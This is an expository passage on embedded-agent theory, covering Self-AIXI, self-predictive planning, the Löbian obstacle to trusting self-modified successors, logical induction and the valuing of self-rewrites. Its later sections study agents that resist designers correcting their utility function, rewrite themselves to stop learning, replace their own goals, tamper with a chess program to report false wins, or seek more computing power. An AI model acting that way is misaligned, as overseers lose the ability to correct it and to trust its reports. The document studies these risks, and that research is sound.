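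Designers could instead force the agent to try every action now and then, a strategy called epsilon-exploration. The agent then learns from experience what the right path leads to. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case that has no bearing on its ordinary choices. Designers could keep exploration unpredictable by, for example, making the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

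An agent that explores by acting at random learns only what happens when nobody expected the action. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and will not hire a thief. If the agent steals once as a random experiment, it may get away with it, because the interviewer could not foresee the theft or sees no point in punishing a single theft. But if the agent learns from this that stealing is profitable and adopts it as a policy, the interviewer will see the policy in the code and reject the agent.

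### An agent that learns its own policy

In most of these examples, the agent's predictions about itself interfere with its choice. Another line of work uses self-prediction as a substitute for planning. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an agent could replace search with self-prediction and still do as well as AIXI. AIXI's planning wastes effort because it searches through all its possible futures at every step and then discards the results. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero save some of this work by training a network to predict the moves that their search will recommend.

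Their agent, Self-AIXI, has two sets of beliefs. One is a weighted mixture of possible environments, ξ, which it updates on its percepts. The other is a weighted mixture of policies that it might be following, ζ (the Greek letter zeta), which it updates on its own actions. After a history *h*, it chooses

$$\pi_S(h) := \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a).$$

Here *Q* is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* now and then behaves as ζ predicts, with later rewards counting for less. Self-AIXI maximises only over its present action and predicts its later ones, whereas AIXI maximises over the later ones too.

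Suppose the agent has two buttons, which give rewards of 0 and 1. At first it has no idea which it will press in future, so it expects an average reward of 0.5 from each later step. It presses the button that gives 1 because the immediate reward is higher. After eight such presses, a simple rule for estimating frequencies gives a probability of 9 in 10 that it will press the same button again, so it expects an average of 0.9 from each later step. Without having made a plan, the agent now predicts its own behaviour almost as well as if it had planned to keep pressing that button.

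Self-AIXI improves by always choosing an action that it estimates to be at least as good as the behaviour it predicted for itself. Each choice becomes part of the history from which it predicts its next actions, so over time it can learn to predict its improvements too.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

The main theorem of Catt and colleagues is that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h_{<t})\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

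where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step *t*. The first term is the value that AIXI's policy would have from that point on, and the second is the value of Self-AIXI's. Both values are estimates by the agent's own beliefs about its environment, and the average is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in the true environment. With a further condition on how well the agent predicts what AIXI's policy would lead to, the gap in actual expected reward also disappears.

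The theorem requires the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, as most results about AIXI do. It also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies that the agent considers. Catt and colleagues did not construct a class of policies that meets this requirement. Adding the missing policy to the class would not be enough, because the addition changes the agent's forecasts of itself, which can change its choices and so produce another policy.

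Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a class of policies that includes the agent's own. They proved that if the class contains every policy a program can compute with the oracle, it also contains a version of Self-AIXI that chooses at random between equally good actions. Their first theorem covers environments whose probabilities a program can calculate to any accuracy. No program can list all such environments, which limits the choice of hypotheses, so a second theorem lets the policies and the environments share one oracle.

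The remaining condition, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", concerns the gap between the best possible value and the value of the agent's policy. It limits how much larger this gap can be after the worst alternative action than after the action the agent takes. If the agent discounts rewards by 10% per step, the expected gap after the alternative can be at most about 11% larger. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues write that nobody has shown this for any combination of policies and environments, and Wyeth says elsewhere that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion.

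### Testing self-prediction

Catt and colleagues also tested the idea on an existing approximation of AIXI. At each step, this program simulates 500 possible futures and takes the action that does best in them. The original version fills in the later actions of each simulated future at random. The new version instead fills them in with a forecast of its own behaviour. Both ran for 10,000 steps on five small tasks. Their average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps were:

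| Task | Random later actions | Self-predicted later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Catt and colleagues count the first two tasks as ties and the other three as wins for self-prediction. The evidence is thin because each result comes from a single run. They note that the original program reaches the best possible performance on these tasks with more data and computing time, so the gain is in speed.

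The experiment does not test the doubtful condition. Both programs searched several steps ahead, which Self-AIXI does not do. Both also acted at random 20% of the time at first, then gradually less, so they had some experience of actions they would not otherwise have chosen.

### Allowing for one's own mistakes

Self-AIXI keeps its model of its own behaviour separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about its environment from its own choice of actions. Wyeth sees it as a theory of how search becomes habit and thinks it makes little sense as a theory of embedded agents. His own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines Self-AIXI's one-step choice with a single set of beliefs about both actions and percepts. It uses a reflective oracle so that those beliefs can include the agent itself.

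Predicting its own behaviour helps an agent in the example of the robot at the nuclear disaster site. AIXI plans to go straight and get 10, so it keeps choosing the radioactive short route over the safe one, which is worth 6, even though half its trips end in a turn and −30. Self-reflective AIXI predicts whether it will turn instead of planning to go straight. If its log of 20 trips contains ten unwanted turns, it expects to turn on about half its future trips, values the short route at −10 and takes the safe one. Hardened AIXI gets the same result with a special patch that recomputes its past choices, which self-reflective AIXI doesn't need.

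Wyeth describes two kinds of interference that the agent can handle. In the first, the agent has lost all control, so every choice is equally good. In the second, each action has a small fixed chance of turning into a different one, and the agent picks the best action with that risk included. He also argues that the agent's estimates become accurate for all its actions if the interference has some chance of producing each of them. He concedes that under this assumption the agent explores without having to choose to, as when radiation makes the robot in the radioactive room try turning.

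Without such help, an agent that doubts itself may never find out what it can do. For example, a new robot at a site where the radiation is gone would go straight every time it entered the room, but it has no record of its behaviour there and starts by giving itself a 50% chance of turning. It therefore values the short route at −10 too, and never enters. It would take the short route only if it believed from the start that its chance of turning was below 10%.

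### Sink or swim

Wyeth gives a simpler example, which he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent stands on one island and wants to reach another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink and drown. The best policy is to jump in and swim.

Suppose that staying is worth 5, arriving is worth 10 and drowning is worth 0. An agent that gives itself a probability *p* of swimming values the jump at 10*p*, so it jumps only if *p* is more than 50%. At 40%, the jump is worth 4 and the agent stays. It then learns nothing about what it would have done in the water, so its estimate never improves. It would have swum, because swimming would have been the better action once it was in the water.

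The "sensible off-policy" condition excludes cases like this. If the agent stays, it can make no later mistakes, so its shortfall is 0. If it jumps, it could get 10 but predicts that its own behaviour will get it only 4, so its shortfall is 6.

The example also shows why a disputed detail in Self-AIXI's definition matters. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one equation in the original paper predicts the agent's later actions without updating on the action under consideration. They think this was probably unintended. Suppose the agent assigns 50% probability to a policy of always staying, but swimming if it ended up in the water, 20% to jumping and swimming, and 30% to jumping and sinking. Without the update, it predicts a 70% chance that it would swim after jumping, so it jumps. With the update, the jump rules out the first policy, the chance of swimming falls to 40%, and it stays.

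AIXI has no such doubts. It values the jump at 10 because it assumes that it will choose to swim. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the assumption is true:

| | The agent always swims | The agent sinks 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, which plans to swim | 10 | 4 |
| An agent that expects to sink 60% of the time | 5 | 5 |

Wyeth suspects that the trade-off is unavoidable. Designers can make an agent trust itself by having it plan as if it will control all its later actions, but then the agent can't account for possible interference with those actions.

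*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a compromise in which an agent plans a fixed number of steps as if it controlled its actions, then relies on self-prediction for later steps. Two steps of planning are enough for sink or swim, since the agent chooses both to jump and to swim. But two steps also cover the choice of route and the choice inside the radioactive room, so the same agent would walk back into the radiation. No fixed number of steps can distinguish these cases, because the agent controls its second action in sink or swim but not in the radioactive room.

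Evidence could distinguish them. If the agent had practised in shallow water and swum eight times out of eight, it would use the frequency rule from the button example to estimate a 90% chance of swimming, and would value the jump at 9. This works if someone lets the agent practise and it generalises from shallow water to deep water.

### A theorem about self-trust that failed

Wyeth also tried to show that a general kind of self-trust would be enough. His theorem was supposed to show that an agent in a deterministic environment would earn a reward arbitrarily close to the best possible if it gave a high enough probability to the hypothesis that it was in the true environment and following its own policy. The agent would not have to assume that its policy was good.

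Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof fails because the agent may underestimate the value of actions outside its policy. He thinks a specially chosen oracle might repair the result, but he doubts the theorem is true as stated.

Sink or swim shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it will stay on its island, and the other 1% consists of hypotheses in which it jumps and sinks. When it considers jumping, it rules out the hypotheses in which it stays, and only those in which it sinks remain. It therefore values jumping at 0 and stays, and it would do the same if it were 99.99% sure of staying. It predicted its own behaviour correctly, but it gets 5 when it could have had 10. This is the five-and-ten problem again, with improbable hypotheses in place of a spurious proof.

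An agent can predict its own behaviour almost perfectly and still choose badly, because it also needs to know how it would behave after actions it does not expect to take. Designers could make an agent confident about this by adjusting its prior, but Wyeth finds that clumsy and would prefer to build the confidence in through logical statements.

### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on the idea of joint beliefs about self and world to develop a theory of agents that interact with other agents. The agent's hypotheses are called "universes", and each describes the agent and its surroundings as one process. The agent updates its beliefs about both whenever it acts or receives a percept. One version of the agent plans all its later actions and ignores its predictions of its own behaviour. Other versions plan a fixed number of steps and rely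 on those predictions for the steps after that.

Joint beliefs matter most when other agents resemble the one making the choice. The paper's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

An agent that regards the other player's choice as independent of its own always expects 1 more from defecting. If the agent instead believes that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability *s*, cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth *s* + 3(1 − *s*), or 3 − 2*s*. It therefore cooperates if *s* is more than 0.75. Against an exact copy, *s* is 1, so the agent cooperates, expecting 2 rather than the 1 it would get from defecting. Yudkowsky had complained in 2003 that AIXI would defect against a copy of itself.

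Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should cooperate with its copy. Causal decision theorists hold that it should defect, because its choice does not affect the copy. The paper sides with evidential decision theory, which joint AIXI also follows, partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because today's predictive models estimate what usually follows an action and cannot easily represent an intervention from outside. That second, practical reason does little to show which theory is correct. Evidential reasoning also led the agent on the left path to conclude that if it went right, it must be damaged. Treating its own action as evidence helps an agent predict what a real copy will do, but harms it when it infers a malfunction that has not happened.

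The paper measures how far an agent's beliefs connect its own policy with its surroundings. Suppose the agent meets another agent, each follows one of the same two policies, and both policies are equally likely for each agent. If the agent thinks that matching policies are more likely, it might give each of the two matching pairs a probability of 0.4, instead of the 0.25 it would give if it treated the policies as independent. The degree of similarity is the logarithm of 0.4/0.25, or about 0.68 bits. When the policies match, this lowers the upper bound on the agent's total prediction error from 2 bits to about 1.3. The bound is worse when they do not match, but averaged over the agent's own prior, joint beliefs never predict worse than separate ones. The paper also proves that the Solomonoff prior always contains some connection of this kind, because a universe with similar agents takes fewer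 bits to describe.

### Equilibria between agents that predict themselves

For its predictions to converge on the truth, the agent needs a grain of truth, meaning that its prior must give nonzero probability to the universe that contains it. Reflective oracles can provide this, but the paper also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and proves that it exists. Unlike an oracle, the inductor is itself a predictor, and the programs in its hypothesis class can consult it. Two agents that use it can predict each other's predictions consistently, without an endless regress.

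The paper then replaces the Nash equilibrium, which assumes that one player can change strategy while the others stay the same. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, every player's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with other players' choices. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is the best response given the players' actual similarities. Mutual cooperation between exact copies can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

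In repeated games where the players can see each other's actions, the paper proves that its agents eventually come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. They reach an objective embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions. When the agents see only part of what happens and do not know the rewards in advance, the result is even weaker, and their policies may be correlated.

The subjective standard is low. Even the agent that stays on its island out of self-doubt meets it, since that agent makes the best choice by its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. According to the paper, agents that plan only a few steps converge to full planning, but again under additional assumptions. The informal argument is that an agent that plans *k* steps learns to predict its own *k*-step plans, so planning *k* more steps gives it the foresight of a 2*k*-step plan, and so on.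 For this to work in the island example, the agent has to end up in the water at some point to learn what it does there.

The paper also applies its theory to existing agents built on large language models. Like the embedded agent, such an agent typically uses one model to predict a sequence that contains both its actions and its observations. Agents built on the same base model are similar in the way the theory describes, so one might use its knowledge of itself to predict the others. The paper argues that current training makes poor use of this ability. Developers usually start with the predictive model and then reinforce whatever worked in the past, although the other agents will have changed by the time the agent uses what it learned. The paper recommends that agents learn from predictions of how they and others will behave.

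The comparison holds for what the models predict, but it doesn't show that they will cooperate with their copies or reach the new equilibria. The theorems also assume exact Bayesian updating and a hypothesis class that contains the true universe, and training a network on a large body of text doesn't guarantee either.

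## Trusting one's later reasoning after self-modification

An agent can predict its own behaviour from its record of past choices as long as the same program makes the next one. If the agent can rewrite that program, it has to judge decisions that a different and perhaps more capable program will make. Suppose the delivery robot can install an update tonight that lets it plan much longer routes. It cannot inspect tomorrow's route before deciding whether to install the update, because only the updated program can find that route.

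MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent cannot predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because it would then already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor more abstractly. Similarly, a beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can be confident that the grandmaster will win. Demski and Garrabrant describe the aim as trusting that one's future self will apply its intelligence to one's own goals, without knowing exactly what it will do.

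AIXI never reasons abstractly about its later choices, because its formula works out each one in full. Expected-utility theory in general also leaves out abstract reasoning, since it assumes that an agent already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. MIRI's researchers therefore studied agents that use formal proofs. A proof can show that every route a program outputs will avoid the stairs, without listing the routes. The researchers thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but considered proofs the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

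### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, concisely describe the difficulty these agents face. As in Orseau and Ring's framework, Fallenstein and Soares's agent treats its later versions as ordinary parts of the world.

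The agent has a fallback action that is unlikely to do harm, such as doing nothing. It also has a suggester, a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, then takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback if it isn't. If the proof system proves only true statements, the agent should never expect to do worse than the fallback.

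Suppose the robot's fallback is to stay in the loading bay, and its suggester proposes installing a new version of the robot's program. The new version has the same design but a better suggester. To approve it, the robot needs a proof that installing it is at least as good as staying put. The natural argument has four steps:

1. The new version will take either its own fallback action or an action for which it has a proof.
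2. Its fallback is at least as good as the old one. (Assume that the robot can prove this.)
3. If the new version has a proof that some action is at least as good as its fallback, then the action really is at least as good.
4. Installing the new version is therefore at least as good as staying put, whatever it goes on to do.

The programmers relied on the same reasoning when they built the robot. But the robot has to carry it out inside its own proof system, and there the third step fails. In general form, the step is the claim that everything the system proves is true. Applied to the statement "0 = 1", this means the system will never prove a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this strength can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

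Limiting the third step to statements about actions does not help. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The robot would therefore need a proof that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, so the fallback would have to be the worst possible policy.

The robot could check any one of the new version's proofs if it had the proof in front of it, but it can't approve in advance all the proofs it hasn't seen. Leaving its program unchanged doesn't avoid the problem, because this model treats an unchanged program as another successor, and the robot has no proof that its own later reasoning will be sound.

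*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in logics of knowledge and belief. If such a logic allows sentences about the agent's own beliefs, Löb's theorem follows from three common assumptions: the agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes every theorem of the logic. Several standard logics then become inconsistent, including those used in most models of agents in game theory and computer science. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid this, which requires weakening at least one of the usual assumptions.

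### Putting a task off forever

If a designer added an axiom that the agent's later proofs are true, the system would be inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the agent would accept even disastrous actions. Fallenstein and Soares use an example called the procrastination paradox to show how this could look to the agent.

An agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

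An agent without the extra axiom cannot complete this argument, so it takes its fallback action and presses the button. Here the Löbian obstacle prevents a bad decision. A remedy must therefore let the agent approve safe rewrites but not endless delay.

### Weaker systems and stronger ones

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest remedy is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system. Level 0 consists of the standard axioms of set theory. Each higher level adds the axiom that everything the level below proves is true. A robot at level 7 can then trust a successor at level 6, which can trust one at level 5. After seven rewrites, the robot reaches level 0 and cannot justify another rewrite.

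Starting at a higher level only postpones running out of levels. If a robot made one decision a second and moved down one level each time, a million levels would last about eleven and a half days. Each successor could also prove less than the one before, even though the rewrites were meant to improve the robot.

Fallenstein found a way to make the levels go up, using an endless series of systems that prove only true statements. Each system can prove that the next is right about statements that a single counterexample would refute, such as "the robot never enters the basement". An agent that uses the series can justify rewriting itself any number of times.

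The restriction excludes "someone will eventually press the button", because no finite wait can refute it, but it still allows many comparisons of expected utility. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each step counts half as much as the one before. All the steps after the tenth can then add only about 0.002 to the total. If a rewrite is worse than the fallback, a long enough finite calculation will therefore show this, so the restriction allows the claim that the rewrite is at least as good. Fallenstein and Soares use this to recover a version of their original argument for agents that discount the future.

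The restriction cannot be dropped entirely. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless series in which each system proves the next one sound for every kind of statement. Such systems can be true only of number systems that contain numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of them might prove that someone presses the button at some numbered step, even though no one presses it at any step with an ordinary number.

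The results for proof-based agents also require little of a successor. Demski and Garrabrant note that these results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which look for an action that is good enough. The suggester's proof, for example, only has to show that an action is no worse than the fallback.

An agent that changes itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement faces another problem. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites any part of its code once it proves that the rewrite is better than leaving the code alone. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it cannot prove this of any rewrite, because it cannot rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. If the system were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later accept a bad proof and happen to adopt the best possible policy, which no rewrite could beat.

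Bill Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), proposes avoiding infinite sets altogether. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, so Hibbard argues that agents need only a logic of finite things, which can be both consistent and complete without violating Gödel's theorem. But if a theory settles questions by checking every possible state of the universe, it is of little use to a machine inside the universe, which could never finish the search.

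### Probabilities in place of proofs

People rarely demand a proof that their later reasoning will be sound, and an agent might also settle for a high probability. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others tried this in 2013, but Fallenstein showed that their system is subject to almost the same procrastination paradox, because probabilities can support the same circular argument for waiting.

*Logical Induction* (2016) presents a later theory that does better. Its reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it thinks for longer. The probabilities work like prices in a market for bets that pay $1 if a statement is true. Programs trade these bets every day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

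This rule requires the reasoner to take its own later probabilities into account. Suppose it gives a statement a probability of 30% today but will predictably give it 60% next month. A program could buy a bet on the statement at 30 cents, sell it at 60, and repeat this whenever the pattern recurred. So if a logical inductor can predict the probability it will assign later, it learns to assign that probability now.

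A logical inductor also comes to trust its later conclusions. Roughly, if it supposes that its later self will give a statement a probability above 80%, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 80% under that supposition. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) contrasts this with the principle "if I prove it, it is true", which makes proof-based agents inconsistent if they adopt it.

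This trust cannot be exact. Consider the sentence "next month, the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the inductor's later probability is 50% or more, the sentence is false, so deferring to that probability would be a mistake. The theorem avoids the problem by giving the inductor only a slightly imprecise view of its later probability, which doesn't show exactly which side of 50% the probability falls on when it is close to 50%.

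The guarantees hold only in the long run, so the inductor's trust in itself may be misplaced for a long time. They also cover only its later beliefs under the same procedure, so the robot can't use them to decide whether to install a different program or to predict whether tomorrow's program will pursue the same goals. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility and must approve their successors. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.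 An agent and its successor can then agree more easily, because both judge by the same starting beliefs.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, described the existing solutions as "by no means satisfactory", although they dealt with both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Researchers find it hard to say what is wrong with these solutions without another test case that the solutions fail.

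### Three ways to value a rewrite

In AIXI's setting, the agent has unlimited computing power, so it can work out what any successor would do. It can still make bad changes to itself if it values the future in the wrong way. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step.

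Suppose an agent has ten steps left and expects a total utility of 6 from its ordinary work. It could instead replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a 1. Its later self would then have no reason to work, and the original function would score the result at 0. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which value the two options as follows:

| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it with a constant 1 |
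|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, so, as Everitt and colleagues prove, replacing its function with a constant 1 is always optimal. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it change its utility function by typing a command. After making the change, it may care only about keeping anyone from changing the function back.

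The ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts its later actions as if its current policy would choose them. It therefore sees no difference between modifying itself and not, and may do either. This is typical of agents, such as AIXI, that are defined on the assumption that nothing can affect the agent itself. The model covers deliberate rewrites and also accidents, such as a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its computer.

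The theorem about ignorant agents comes close to proving the anvil problem, but it assumes that a modification affects the agent's percepts only through the actions its later self takes. An anvil would violate this assumption because it also breaks motors and cameras, which changes the percepts directly. And because the theorem is about indifference, it shows that an ignorant agent might damage its reasoning, but not that it eventually will.

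The realistic agent predicts what its modified self would do, judges the result by its current utility function, and leaves that function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal when judged this way, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions according to the original utility function. However, an adopted policy may behave badly in situations that never arise.

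Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result, but for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent remains safe even if it chooses arbitrarily between options it values equally. The difference matters because Hibbard's rule would also keep an ignorant agent from modifying itself. That agent sees no gain in a rewrite, so it leaves itself unchanged without understanding why it should.

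If the designers of a realistic agent made a mistake in its utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove any rule that makes it explore, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

An intact utility function also does not guarantee good results. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess agent might still tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes an agent that never modifies its goals but whose true performance falls because it improves itself by a measure that only approximates the real objective. For instance, a delivery robot that judges updates by the number of parcels it scans might adopt one that raises scans from 90 to 95 a day but lowers deliveries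 from 85 to 70.

### Why an upgrade is harder to foresee than damage

Everitt and colleagues assume that the realistic agent knows exactly how each action would change its program and what the changed program would do. They name the first assumption as the next to relax. The second removes the problem of Vingean reflection, but it requires unlimited computation, and an agent with unlimited computation gains nothing from an upgrade.

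A bounded agent could benefit from an upgrade, but it can predict the effects of damage more easily. Suppose the robot has ten options at each turn and plans five turns ahead, so it compares 100,000 routes. If a fault cut its planning to three turns, it would compare only 1,000 routes, so the robot can work out what the damaged version would do with 1% of its usual effort. An upgrade to ten turns would compare ten billion routes, so predicting the upgraded version's choice this way would take 100,000 times the robot's usual effort.

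The levels of proof systems have the same asymmetry. A robot at level 7 can prove that a successor at level 6 reasons soundly, but a robot at level 6 cannot prove that a successor at level 7 does.

The robot may still be able to predict how well the upgrade would perform, as Hibbard's self-modelling agents do. Such an agent calculates from its history how much value followed each action. It then learns to predict this value for its next action, much as it predicts its next observation. Since it looks no further ahead than the next action, it does not have to assume anything about the form it will have later.

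Suppose the robot has rented extra computing power on 20 days and delivered an average of 70 parcels on those days, compared with 60 on similar days without it. It can predict that renting again would gain it about ten parcels, without knowing which routes it would find. Hibbard develops the idea further in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), where he denies that the approach is circular. The agent's choices depend on a model of what those choices lead to, but it can learn that model from past results.

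A record of this kind is good evidence about upgrades similar to earlier ones, but weak evidence about a much larger upgrade or one that works well for 20 days and then fails disastrously. Hibbard also recommends testing proposed agents in a simulated world before anyone uses them, even if someone claims to have proved them safe. He points out that engineers test processor chips as well as proving their designs correct. People would look at the results only after the simulation had ended, so that the agent could not bribe them to interfere. Such a test could show what a more capable successor would do, but only to someone with enough computing power to run the successor.

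*World-models containing self-models* treats self-modelling as less of an obstacle. It argues that self-modelling is a problem for uncomputable agents such as AIXI, though reflective oracles largely solve it, and that computable agents can probably learn about themselves along with the rest of the world. This is plausible for abilities an agent already has and can observe, but the agent has no record of how it will perform after an upgrade.

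Hardened AIXI, which recomputes its past choices instead of relying on its log, might come to want more computing power. Suppose a practical approximation of it had one second for each choice last year and now has a minute to recompute each one. It sees that its body took the stairs last year, but the longer calculation gives "ramp". The agent could conclude that something had corrupted its choice, as radiation might have done. If such discrepancies were common on slow processors and rare on fast ones, it might infer that slow processors interfere with its actions and try to fix the problem by getting a faster one.

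Wyeth leaves open whether this would happen. His equivalence theorem does not settle it, because the theorem assumes that the agent recomputes its original choices exactly, and here the longer calculation changes them. The agent would also have to extrapolate, because it can compare last year's choices with today's but cannot yet compute the better choices that would make today's look corrupted.

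Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models that improve themselves. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Löbian obstacle rules out full certification of a successor and aims for approximate trust over a limited period. It argues that the main thing such systems lack is an accurate model of how they process inputs, make errors and respond to changes in themselves. Without one, improvement by trial and error stalls because the system can't predict its own behaviour well enough to guide its changes. The Vingean principle implies that no such model could predict a more capable successor's answers, but it might predict how often the successor would be wrong and on what kinds of problem.
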